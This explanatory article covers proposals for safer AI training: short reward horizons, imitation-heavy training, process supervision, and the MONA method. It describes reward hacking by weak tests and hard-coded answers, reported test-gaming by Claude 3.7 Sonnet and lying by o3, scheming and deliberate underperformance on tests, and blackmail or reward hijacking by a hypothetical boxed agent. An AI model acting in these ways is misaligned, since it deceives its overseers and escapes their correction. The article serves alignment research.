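# Proposals to keep short horizons, imitation and process supervision in the training of frontier AI

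## How assistants are trained and what the proposals would keep

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, neural networks that learn from data to write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Until about 2024, developers trained assistants mostly to imitate human text, then adjusted them using people's ratings of single responses. Since then, they have added a lot of training in which a model works through a long task and receives a reward based on the result. Some AI safety researchers want developers to keep certain features of the older method as models become more capable. They propose short horizons in training, imitation of people as the main source of ability, and rewards for how a model works instead of for its results.

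### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. In the first stage, pretraining, the network reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to make the token that actually came next more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, this process takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining takes most of the compute (the computing power used in training) for the family of open-source models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

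Pretraining is literally imitation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that an observation of what comes next in a text turns directly into the behaviour of writing it. He argues that people copy others because they want to, whereas a pretrained network copies without any such motive. This stage produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks.

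The model acquires that habit through supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, and train the model to predict the answers. This is imitation again, but of a much smaller body of text. In distillation, a variant of this stage, a model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger model, so it imitates people only indirectly.

ChatGPT's training added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning (RL), a model acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In RLHF, the assistant writes two responses to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. Its scores for the assistant's new responses serve as the reward. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes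 the choices as quick and local, with raters judging the text in front of them and the training signal leaving out what happened when somebody acted on the answer.

From late 2024, developers began using RL with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from a check that a computer can run, such as whether the final number is right or whether a program passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 with showing that RL could teach reasoning. Such models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers also apply the method to agents, models that act through tools such as a command line. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists DeepSWE, a coding agent rewarded only for verified completion of the task, and Qwen3-Coder, whose developers ran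 long multi-turn tasks in 20,000 environments in parallel.

Even heavy RL starts from behavior the model learned by imitation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, compares RL to a sculptor because it reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one that never occurs. According to the guide, teams that train models for reasoning and agent work often skip preference ratings and go straight from fine-tuning to verifiable rewards.

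### A bug fix in thirty steps

An agent might, for example, have to repair an online shop's software because the checkout crashes whenever a customer enters two discount codes. The agent works in steps, each consisting of one action followed by a response from the computer or a reward. In steps 1 to 5 it reads the code and reproduces the crash. At step 6 it writes a test for double discounts, because the project has none. At step 22 it edits the checkout code, and at step 30 it submits its work. The developer then runs all the tests, including the agent's, and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The thirty steps make up one **episode**, a complete attempt at a task.

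The reward rule comes from *SWE-Master* (2026), a training method for bug-fixing agents. The reward is 1 if the agent's repair passes every test, including those that passed before the repair, and 0 otherwise. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe. The part where the agent writes a test comes from an experiment that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, ran at Google DeepMind.

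A reward of this kind is an **outcome-based reward**: it depends only on the final result. It is practical for developers because, as *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) explains, nobody can define the correct sequence of steps for a software task, but anyone can measure whether the tests pass. However, this measure can miss correct solutions and accept work done badly. Early in the *SWE-Master* training, about 20% of attempts ran out of their allowance of text or turns, often while the agent was still rechecking its work, and about 24.3% of those had solved the problem without submitting the solution. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) found that 10.7% of passing attempts succeeded through blind retries, skipped checks or similar disorder, with rates from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models.

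With **process-based supervision**, the developer would reward the steps themselves. A human or model reviewer looks at the test from step 6 and judges whether it is a good test, without knowing how the episode ends. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought set out the distinction between process and outcome in 2022, using the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no earlier launches of the telescope to go by, but expected it to work because they understood the plan and the parts. Ought treats process and outcome as two ends of a spectrum, with most real systems somewhere in between.

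Supervision can score every step and still be based on outcomes rather than process. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) restores the computer to its state at a chosen step, has the agent try a different action there, runs both versions to the end and rewards the step by the difference in their final results. Step 22 would have its own score, but that score would still depend on whether the tests passed.

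The **optimisation horizon** concerns a different matter, namely which rewards can reinforce a given action. When ordinary RL trains step 6, it tries to maximise the sum

r₆ + γr₇ + γ²r₈ + … + γ²⁴r₃₀

where r₆ is the reward at step 6 and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In the bug fix every reward before the last is zero. If the tests pass, step 6 therefore gets credit of γ²⁴, which is about 0.79 when γ is 0.99. **Myopic optimisation** cuts the sum off after the first term or the first few. With a cut before step 30, step 6 receives no credit at all, and neither a careful test nor a careless one gains anything from the eventual pass. A developer who shortens the horizon therefore has to find some other signal for the early steps.

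*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "horizon" in another common sense, the number of steps a task requires. In this sense, the bug fix has a horizon of thirty steps however the developer trains the agent.

**Reward hacking** is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers did not want. Farquhar and colleagues divide it into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough to earn the reward. Suppose the test from step 6 is sound and checks the total for a particular basket of goods. At step 22 the agent could write code that recognises that basket and returns the expected total, but gives wrong totals for every other basket.

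Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps that raise the reward only in combination. Suppose that at step 6 the agent writes a test that checks only that the checkout does not crash. At step 22 it stops the crash by making the checkout ignore the second discount code. Customers now pay too much, but all the tests pass and the reward is 1. A thorough test would have exposed the bad edit, and without the edit the weak test would have kept failing. Farquhar and colleagues think single-step reward hacking is often easier to catch. A reviewer can see the whole trick by reading the hard-coded basket, whereas the weak test at step 6 just looks like a short test.

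### Three proposals that a developer can adopt separately

Under the short-horizon proposal, developers would train each action only on its immediate or near-term reward, so that a payoff late in the episode cannot reinforce an early step. Under pretraining-dominated training, they would spend most of the compute on imitation and only a small part on RL. Under process-based supervision, they would reward steps based on a reviewer's judgment of how good they are, not on the results that follow.

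Horizon and type of reward vary independently, as four ways of training the bug-fixing agent show.

| | Outcome-based reward | Process-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Short horizon** | The developer runs the tests straight after each edit, and the result trains that edit alone. | A reviewer scores each step, and the score trains that step alone. |
| **Long horizon** | The developer runs the tests after step 30, and the result trains all thirty steps. | A reviewer scores each step, and each step is trained on its own score plus all later ones. |

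Both long-horizon recipes let later scores reinforce step 6, so the agent can learn to use that step to make later ones score well, even when a reviewer grades every step. Farquhar and colleagues observed this kind of hacking in ordinary RL with step-level rewards, and designed MONA, which optimises one step at a time, to prevent it. However, in either short-horizon recipe, the hard-coded basket at step 22 still earns reward if the tests or the reviewer miss it.

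How much of the training is imitation is a separate choice, since any of the four recipes could follow a long pretraining run and use little compute or a lot. The assistants of 2022 to 2024 happened to combine versions of all three features. Most of their training was imitation, a rated episode was usually a single response, and the rater judged that response before anyone had acted on it. To the extent that these assistants behaved well, it is therefore impossible to tell from their behaviour which feature was responsible.

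### The shared premise and the dispute over it

Advocates of the three proposals tend to assume that short horizons, imitation and process supervision help explain why earlier assistants behaved acceptably. On imitation, Byrnes argues that when a current model does something skilful, the main reason is that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. Kind words in human text usually come without a hidden plan, and the model learns that pattern. RLHF then selects for pleasant behaviour, while RL with verifiable rewards selects for whatever succeeds at the task.

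Byrnes illustrates how much each training stage contributes with figures that he calls somewhat made up. A model's chance of writing a correct proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RL with verifiable rewards. The illustration depends heavily on the choice of scale, because pretraining supplies about 95% of the improvement measured in powers of ten, while the last stage supplies nearly all of the gain in problems solved.

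Some experiments support the idea that pretraining shapes a model's conduct as well as its ability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) indicates that the text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions, and that later training dampens this effect without removing it. The concern about long horizons rests mostly on judgement. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that small amounts of RL mostly draw out a character already present in the base model. He thinks large amounts of outcome-based RL on long real-world tasks could create an agent with lasting goals of its own, though he also thought developers had barely begun such training. In early 2024 he had put the chance that such training would prove catastrophic at 20 to 25%, against 5 to 10% for pretraining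 alone, and he has since lowered the pretraining figure to 1 to 5%.

Other researchers dispute the premise. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, concedes that the first models trained with heavy RL behaved worryingly, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gaming its test cases and o3 often lying. But he reports that Anthropic's models became markedly better behaved between May and November 2025, while RL was still growing. He measured this with an automated audit, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the transcript. He calls the audit very imperfect, and the comparison ends with the models of late 2025. The fixes he describes included demonstrations and data for reward models, so part of the improvement came from the older tools. *Alignment will happen by default*, a forum post, goes further, claiming that RL has produced far less reward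 hacking than its author expected and that every release reduces it.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is more pessimistic about current models and attributes their problems mainly to poor RL. This partly fits the premise, but a developer could as easily respond by improving RL as by using less of it.

The older assistants also behaved badly at times. Byrnes himself mentions the death threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticises the rating of single responses for favouring flattery that comforts users now but weakens their judgement over time. This objection concerns how far ahead raters look, and a developer could ask them to consider distant effects while still training each response on its own rating alone.

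The arguments for two of the proposals would hold even if the premise were false. If the reward at step 30 cannot reinforce step 6, training gives the agent no incentive to plant a weak test at step 6, whatever earlier chatbots were like. Farquhar and colleagues make this argument about future systems with strongly superhuman abilities and advise against using their method on today's. Ought's case for process supervision starts from tasks such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, where outcome data will not arrive in time to train on. Ought adds that a system not trained on an outcome measure has no incentive to game one.

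Pretraining-dominated training depends most on the premise. Hubinger gives it some separate theoretical support. He and his co-authors argued in 2023 that training purely on prediction should yield a predictor rather than an agent with goals, and he thinks later scaling has borne this out. The argument covers only the base model, so it doesn't settle how much RL a developer can add before the model stops resembling the human text it was trained on.

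## Limiting how far ahead an AI is rewarded for planning

Short horizons appeal to safety researchers because they give an agent no reason to plant something like the weak test at step 6. Researchers often call such training "myopic", but they also use the word for other things, and achieving one kind of myopia does not guarantee the others.

### Four meanings of myopia

A developer can make episodes short. The bug-fixing agent, for example, might work for five steps, collect a reward and start afresh on another task. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), warns against relying on the developer's own label for an episode. He separates the intuitive episode, a natural-looking unit such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, from the incentivised episode, the stretch of time after an action over which training directly pushes the model to care about results. If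 training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode lasts at most six months, because nothing that happens later can affect training. A developer can also lengthen the incentivised episode by accident. Carlsmith's example is going back to edit the rewards of old episodes, which could produce a model that cares whether anyone edits its recorded reward, however far in the future.

A hard cutoff leaves the episode at its full length. Under a five-step cutoff, an agent can still spend thirty steps fixing a bug, but only the rewards from steps 6 to 10 are used to train its action at step 6.

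In ordinary RL, the discount factor γ shrinks later rewards but doesn't remove them unless γ is 0. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a discount factor of 0 is the same as a one-step cutoff.

Short episodes, cutoffs and discounts are training settings. In the remaining sense, a finished model is myopic if its choices do not depend on anything that happens after a certain point. A developer cannot set this property directly, and much of the dispute over short horizons is about whether the training settings produce it.

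Discounting future reward limits planning less than a cutoff does. Suppose an agent gives up 0.1 in reward now to get an administrator's password, and using the password earns it 1 twenty steps later. At a discount of 0.9 per step, the later reward counts as 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the action comes out about 0.02 ahead and training reinforces it. Under a five-step cutoff, the later reward counts for nothing and the action loses 0.1. The difference grows if the password brings repeated rewards, such as 1 on each of ten consecutive steps.

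| How training counts later rewards | One payoff of 1, twenty steps later | Payoffs of 1 on ten steps in a row, starting twenty steps later |
|---|---|---|
| In full | +0.90 | +9.90 |
| Discount of 0.99 | +0.72 | +7.72 |
| Discount of 0.9 | +0.02 | +0.69 |
| Discount of 0.8 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Five-step cutoff | −0.10 | −0.10 |

A discount of 0.8 seems to make the action not worthwhile here, but a single reward of 9 would make it worthwhile again. If no reward can exceed 1, a strong discount works much like a cutoff for actions that give up some reward. An action that gives up nothing keeps a slight advantage however late its reward comes, although in practice the advantage soon becomes too small to distinguish from training noise.

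Under cutoffs longer than one step, rewards beyond the cutoff can also affect the agent's behaviour. With a two-step cutoff, the rewards at steps 7 and 8 shape the agent's behaviour at step 7. Training for step 6 counts the reward at step 7, which depends on that behaviour, so the reward at step 8 indirectly affects behaviour at step 6. Farquhar and colleagues find this influence hard to predict, but think it is probably milder than the effect of directly rewarding step 6 for distant results.

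### The safety argument and the sealed room

The safety argument for short horizons is that training that counts rewards far into the future reinforces acquiring resources, influence and control over one's own evaluation, because these help an agent earn almost any later reward. When training counts only near rewards, the same behaviour takes effort and earns no reward. On this argument, a model that has never gained from preparing for the distant future is less likely to develop goals that reach beyond the episode.

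Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) give the starkest version of the first premise in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They imagine an RL agent, far more capable than current ones, that could take over the world, neutralise everyone able to stop it, and give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life. They call this reward hijacking and regard it as correct behaviour for a reward maximiser. It follows from the instrumental convergence thesis, which they take from Steve Omohundro (2008). On this thesis, an agent with a goal is likely to seek power because power makes almost any goal easier to achieve.

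This reasoning assumes that the agent can find such a plan and that the task offers something worth acquiring, which many training tasks do not. In the bug fix, the weak test at step 6 is the closest the agent gets to controlling its own evaluation. The first premise is more convincing for long, open-ended tasks, such as running a business for months, where money, access and reputation build up and make later gains easier.

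To remove the incentive to seek power in the outside world, Cohen and colleagues designed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which combines limited episodes with a sealed room. The AI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. BoMAI plans ahead freely within an episode, but it chooses its actions only to maximise that episode's total reward. It can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when it has already received all of that reward, so power outside the room is useless to it.

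*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer version of the work, addresses two gaps in this reasoning. First, BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and may at first wrongly believe that outside events affect its reward. Second, the reward is a number in a memory chip, which somebody could change after the door opens. BoMAI might suppose that its reward is whatever number the computer ends up storing, and trick the operator into starting an outside process that alters it. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this supposition fits BoMAI's experience as well as the truth does.

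Their solution is to favour world models that use little memory. BoMAI considers a huge set of these models, which are programs that predict the next observation and reward. Each program's starting weight includes the factor β^Space, where Space is the memory the program can use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. A program that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Assuming this is true of all sufficiently accurate programs, the researchers prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually plans only with models in which outside events it has caused do not affect the episode's reward.

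The evidence for the assumption is thin, and Cohen and colleagues call it preliminary. They took ten RL test environments from a public leaderboard and found the smallest neural network that scored above the median in each. The networks for the three smallest environments were 8 to 24 units wide, and those for the two largest were 400 and 1,600. This compares unrelated environments, whereas the assumption is about one environment with and without its surroundings.

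They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor. BoMAI hands an episode to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so, and because there is only a finite amount to learn, it does this less and less often. The design can't be run in practice, because BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world and many rival versions of it. The researchers hope its safety features can carry over to practical systems.

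The room also does not make BoMAI honest. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, and correct ones only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues think this can be fixed by trial and error, for example by using the next episode to ask for the best argument that the previous proposal will fail. They take blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI could threaten damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. But it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room.

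This guarantee depends on the room as much as on the episode limit. An agent that browses the web or runs code on live servers affects the outside world during its episode, and that influence can earn it reward before the episode ends. A one-step cutoff does not require the room. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary RL gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, while one-step optimisation limits this incentive to the current state, the current reward and the overseer's judgement of the current action. The agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about that action.

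### How distant results can still affect training

Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) challenges the second premise on this point. Daniel Filan retold the argument when he interviewed David Lindner, a co-author of MONA, on the podcast AXRP. An overseer who judges whether an action is useful has to imagine where it leads. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph and pictures the finished work. The book will be propaganda for AI, but the overseer either finds it persuasive or notices only that it will sell, and so gives the first paragraph a high score. Training has then reinforced the first step of a long plan because of how the plan ends, even though the AI received no reward from beyond the cutoff.

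Lindner replied that such a plan may well score best under myopic training, but that training is unlikely to find it. Training changes a model a little at a time, and the early steps of a reward hack usually look odd to an overseer who does not see their purpose, so they score lower than ordinary good work. He thought arguments like Ngo's assume a model that is already planning to deceive.

Filan answered with an example in which small steps are enough. An AI that designs chemicals happens on one that makes the overseer slightly woozy and contented. The overseer imagines approving of the chemical later, takes that as a good sign, and approves of it now. Each slightly stronger version then scores a little better. Lindner accepted that this could happen, and attributed it to the future reward leaking into the overseer's present judgement.

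The disagreement is about how often an overseer foresees a good result without noticing the bad way it comes about. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to reward the first step, and one who foresees both will refuse to. Filan suggested that delegation could produce the dangerous case, where the overseer foresees only the good result. For example, the AI proposes to set up a program or a company to pursue some target, and the overseer approves the target but cannot follow the method. Lindner thought this case was rare when a person thinks a plan through, and more likely if the judgement came from a prediction market, where some traders might spot the trick and bet on its success. A short horizon therefore keeps actual later results out of training, but forecasts of those results, including any mistakes in them, still affect it.

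Distant results can also affect training through how developers choose among models. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger and colleagues studied systems that change the data they later receive, such as a recommender whose suggestions alter its audience. Such a system can improve its score by changing people instead of serving them better. Designers want this incentive to stay hidden, meaning that the system does not act on it, but the researchers warn that a change to the learning algorithm or training regime can reveal it.

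One such change is an outer loop, a process that surrounds ordinary training and adjusts it according to results. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of a customer-service agent with a one-step cutoff, releases them all for a month, keeps the two whose customers return most often, and builds the next twenty from those. No individual update rewards an early action for a late result, but a version that happens to make customers dependent on it survives the selection and passes the behaviour on to the next generation. Over many rounds, the company would be selecting for strategies that take a month to work.

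Krueger and colleagues respond that designers can control which incentives training reveals. This lets them discourage a whole class of strategies, such as any that rely on manipulating people's preferences, without knowing what each one looks like. For the customer-service company, this would mean choosing among versions by the same short-horizon scores it used in training. This would be hard for a business that wants to keep its most profitable version. However, choosing two agents out of twenty each month puts far less pressure on the agents than the thousands of updates in an RL run, so an outer loop would probably take a long time to produce elaborate plans.

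### Goals that reach beyond the episode

A separate difficulty with the third premise is that a model can pursue distant results that training never rewarded. BoMAI avoids this because its program explicitly calculates which actions maximise the current episode's reward. Developers of neural networks cannot write in an objective this way. They reward behaviour, and a network that behaves in the rewarded way earns the same reward whatever it is aiming for.

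Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn to want gold coins over all time, and that goal could earn just as much reward within the ten minutes. He compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and cannot have selected for effects a trillion years away, yet some people care about that future. A long-term goal might even earn more reward than a short-term one, for instance if it is simpler and leaves the model more capacity for collecting coins.

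The difference matters to Carlsmith because he is studying scheming, in which a model performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He lists three prerequisites. The model must understand its own situation, including that it is in training and what earns reward. It must care about what happens after the episode. It must believe that earning reward now will help it, or other AIs, gain power to serve those later goals. Short horizons are meant to prevent the second.

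If these limits work, models become easier to test. Carlsmith imagines asking a model to hack into a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen, where anyone could check whether it succeeded. A model that wants only reward within the episode has no reason to hide its ability, whereas a schemer might fail on purpose. A model with other goals confined to the episode would pursue them during a test, even if that reduced its reward, and so reveal them. Both kinds of non-schemer could still deceive people within an episode, for example to avoid being shut down halfway through, and the longer the episode, the more this resembles scheming.

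Carlsmith argues that a short horizon removes the direct pressure towards long-term goals, and that it remains at least possible for an AI to earn full reward without them. This supports the third premise as a claim about likelihood, but the examples about coins and evolution cannot show how much less likely such goals become.

He also describes a case in which the developer wants the model to have a long-term goal. A company might reward a model immediately for actions that seem likely to raise long-run profit. If the reviewers are good enough, the highest-scoring model may be one that aims at long-run profit. This is close to what Farquhar and colleagues intend when they pair one-step optimisation with an overseer who looks ahead. They want an agent that is trained myopically but plans for the future in ways the overseer understands.

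Human text is another source of long-term planning. People write about saving for retirement, plotting revenge and building careers, and a model learns to produce such plans in pretraining, before any RL. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained one step at a time can still act over long periods, just as a model trained to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs. They add that a model whose developers have given it a stable character might pursue reward hacks its RL never encouraged, a concern they also credit to Ngo.

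One reply is that people can usually follow plans learned from people, unlike the opaque strategies that long-horizon RL might discover. A reviewer is more likely to notice a scheme that resembles one from a novel. Short-horizon training was also never meant to prevent every kind of misalignment. When Filan asked, Lindner agreed that MONA mostly addresses outer misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that training rewards. Inner misalignment, in which a model has bad aims that training never rewarded, needs other remedies. The third premise is therefore easiest to defend in a weaker form, which is that short horizons remove one source of long-term goals but not the others.

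Short training episodes also do not limit how long a model works once people are using it. Many agents keep memory files, and when a task involves more text than the model can take in, the model writes a summary from which a new session continues. Forty sessions, each no longer than a training episode, can add up to a week-long project, with each session picking up the week's goal from the notes. Carlsmith raises a related possibility, that the most important future AIs may be agents whose goals come mainly from users' instructions. If such an agent had a harmful goal and realised that people would intervene if they found out, it too could pretend to be well behaved.

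BoMAI remembers all its earlier episodes and uses them to predict the world, but chooses actions only for the current episode's reward. Memory by itself therefore does not create long-term aims, which have to come from the instructions, the notes or the model's existing tendencies. If each training episode was no longer than one session, training never rewarded a note for its effect on a later session, and people can read the notes at every handover. This protection disappears if the developer trains on the whole chain of sessions and rewards the final result, because the incentivised episode, in Carlsmith's terms, is then the entire project, whatever the developer calls a session. Updating a released model on its users' reactions over several weeks could have the same effect.

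### The harm short-horizon feedback may do to users

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Remi Denton and colleagues at Google have the opposite worry, that developers already train assistants on feedback that is too short-term. They define alignment myopia as a narrow focus on users' immediate preferences, with too little attention to longer-term consequences. A rater or user can see at once that an answer saved time or gave comfort, but the harms described in the paper build up over months and affect people's thinking skills, relationships, emotional resilience and sense of control over their own lives.

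They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI raised productivity at first while the specialists' expertise gradually eroded. Other research they review indicates that flattering assistants make people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship. But AI companions can improve well-being and reduce loneliness for people who already have a moderate social network, and practising a difficult conversation with an AI can make the real one easier. The researchers do not blame current training methods alone, and they admit that it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to a particular model behaviour.

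This worry conflicts with the safety argument only if developers start to reward measured long-run outcomes. Denton and colleagues recount how recommender systems first maximised clicks and likes, then turned to "long-term value", which platforms mostly measured by whether people kept coming back. Optimising for those measures often failed to reduce addiction and other harms, and sometimes made them worse. This result is expected under the first premise of the safety argument, because a system rewarded when users return next month gets more reward by making them dependent.

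Denton and colleagues propose remedies that include turning long-term evidence into training objectives, measures and limits on training data. Limits on data are compatible with short horizons, and so is a training objective if the evidence goes into the instructions for raters, who then judge each response by its probable effects. An objective that rewards the model when the long-term result arrives would bring back the incentives that short horizons are meant to remove. The remedies also raise the question of who decides what is good for users, and Denton and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

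When training relies on raters' forecasts, nothing in the training corrects a forecast that turns out to be wrong. In the study of cancer specialists, someone rating the assistant in its first month would have seen mainly the productivity gains. To correct the raters' forecasts, a developer who keeps the horizon short would have to wait for a study like that one to finish and then rewrite the raters' instructions.

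## MONA, a method that optimises one step at a time

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains each step as if the episode ended there. Short-horizon training needs a forecast of where each step will lead. In MONA, an overseer, either a person or a model, provides it by scoring each step on how useful it looks for the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

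The researchers who proposed MONA compare the strategies that people can understand to an area lit by a spotlight. Many other safety methods try to widen that area so that overseers can judge more of what an agent does. MONA leaves the area as it is and gives the agent no reason to step outside it, which should work even if the overseer could not recognise bad behaviour there. But the agent also won't learn brilliant strategies that nobody would have approved in advance, such as Move 37, with which AlphaGo baffled top Go players.

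### The two objectives

For step 6 of the bug fix, ordinary RL maximises r₆ + γr₇ + γ²r₈ + … + γ²⁴r₃₀, while MONA maximises

r₆ᴵ + r₆ᴬ

Here r₆ᴵ is the instant reward, which arrives straight after the action, and r₆ᴬ is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. Lindner told Filan that the instant reward mostly measures outcomes and is often zero in the middle of a task. In the bug fix, the reward for passing the tests would train only step 30, and anything the agent learned about steps 1 to 29 would come from approval.

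Scoring every step is not enough by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that at step 6 the overseer gives a thorough test 0.8 and a weak one 0.3, and that the weak test raises the agent's chance of a final reward of 1 from 20% to 90%. With γ at 0.99, the final reward at step 30 is worth about 0.79 at step 6, so the weak test gains about 0.55 in expected later reward and loses 0.5 in approval. Ordinary RL therefore favours the weak test, even though the overseer correctly gave it a lower score. MONA favours the thorough test because it leaves out the later reward.

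When they announced the method, Farquhar and colleagues distinguished two ways RL can teach foresight. In ordinary RL, foresight comes mostly from optimisation, because training credits an action with all the later rewards it leads to, including ones nobody anticipated. In MONA, it comes only from the overseer's reward, so training favours an action for its future effects only if the overseer expected them. The agent may still do things no person would do, such as working at a speed and scale people can't match, or proposing a new idea and explaining it well enough to win approval.

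MONA requires that approval never depend on what actually happens after the action. The overseer may spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences, ask the agent to explain itself, or use a model that applies written principles, but may not judge the action by its results. This excludes many automatic ways of scoring steps, including the replay method described earlier, which scores step 22 by its effect on the final tests. Letting the agent explain itself has a drawback, because a persuasive explanation for a bad action is a single-step reward hack.

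MONA requires little change to a standard training set-up. The agent works through complete episodes as usual. Before each update, the developer cuts the episodes into one-step pieces, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs the ordinary training algorithm on the pieces.

RLHF on single chat responses is already close to this, because each score trains only one response. The MONA researchers regard it as approximately the fully myopic end of a range with ordinary RL at the other end. MONA applies the same principle to agents that take many actions, explicitly asks the overseer to look ahead, and allows some reward from the environment.

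An M-step version of the method falls between MONA and ordinary RL. It trains each step on the instant rewards of M steps, starting with the current one, plus one approval reward for the position the agent has then reached. It is the same as MONA when M is 1 and the same as ordinary RL when M is the length of the episode. In the bug-fix example, setting M to 10 would mean training step 6 on the instant rewards of steps 6 to 15, plus the overseer's approval reward for the state of the repair after step 15. Farquhar and colleagues generally expect a larger M to give a more capable agent with more potential for multi-step reward hacking.

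MONA's safety also depends on the size of a step. The MONA paper defines a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment, for example after one turn of dialogue or one web request. If a developer bundled fifty commands into one step, the overseer would have to judge all fifty together, and the agent could carry out a whole trick within that step. The paper advises keeping steps safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm within one, but acknowledges that nobody knows what that size is for strongly superhuman agents.

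### The theorem about incentives

The proof that MONA removes the incentive to control later states uses a causal influence diagram, a chart with arrows from causes to effects among the agent's action, the states that follow and the rewards. It applies a criterion that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2021, under which an agent has an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximise.

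In ordinary RL, the action at step 6 changes the code, which changes what the agent faces at step 7, and so on until the test results at step 30. Training counts every reward along the way, so the agent can gain by controlling any later state. Under MONA, actions still affect later states, so a weak test at step 6 still makes the final tests easier to pass. But training counts only two rewards for step 6, its instant reward and its approval, and neither depends on any later state.

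The theorem concerns what training rewards and cannot guarantee what an agent does. The researchers illustrate this with a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. The path that looks best over two steps turns bad later, and the one-step agent avoids it by luck. The opening move of a long hack might also happen to score well on its own, and a myopic agent might then stumble into the rest. The researchers think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks, and they doubt it would happen often.

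The MONA paper also proves two results about how well the method can perform. If approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible strategy, MONA finds a best strategy. If approval equals the expected future reward under an expert's strategy, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. At each step it picks the action with the highest expected reward if the expert took over afterwards, whereas an agent that imitated the expert perfectly would only match the expert.

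However, both proofs measure success by the same reward that developers distrust. If the highest-scoring strategy in a task is a hack, an overseer who approved steps for their contribution to the score would lead MONA to the hack too. The overseer has to judge steps by what people want from the task, and the method's safety depends on how well the overseer can do that.

### Two experiments with a language model

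The weak test in the bug fix is based on an experiment the researchers call Test-driven Development. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, on two-step episodes. The agent received a short programming problem in plain English, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code. The set-up represents work in which developers can check only part of the result and rely on the agent to help define success.

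A frozen copy of the same model, which training no longer changed, rated each test from 0 to 1. The researchers instructed it to check whether the test's input was valid and the expected answer correct, but not whether the ten tests covered the problem. The reward for the code was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for writing tests counted a tenth as much. The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation, with tests that the agent never saw.

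Gemini could already solve problems like these, so to leave RL something to improve, the prompt told the agent that it was a bad programmer whose task was to write an incorrect solution. The researchers think the prompt also affected learning in subtle ways.

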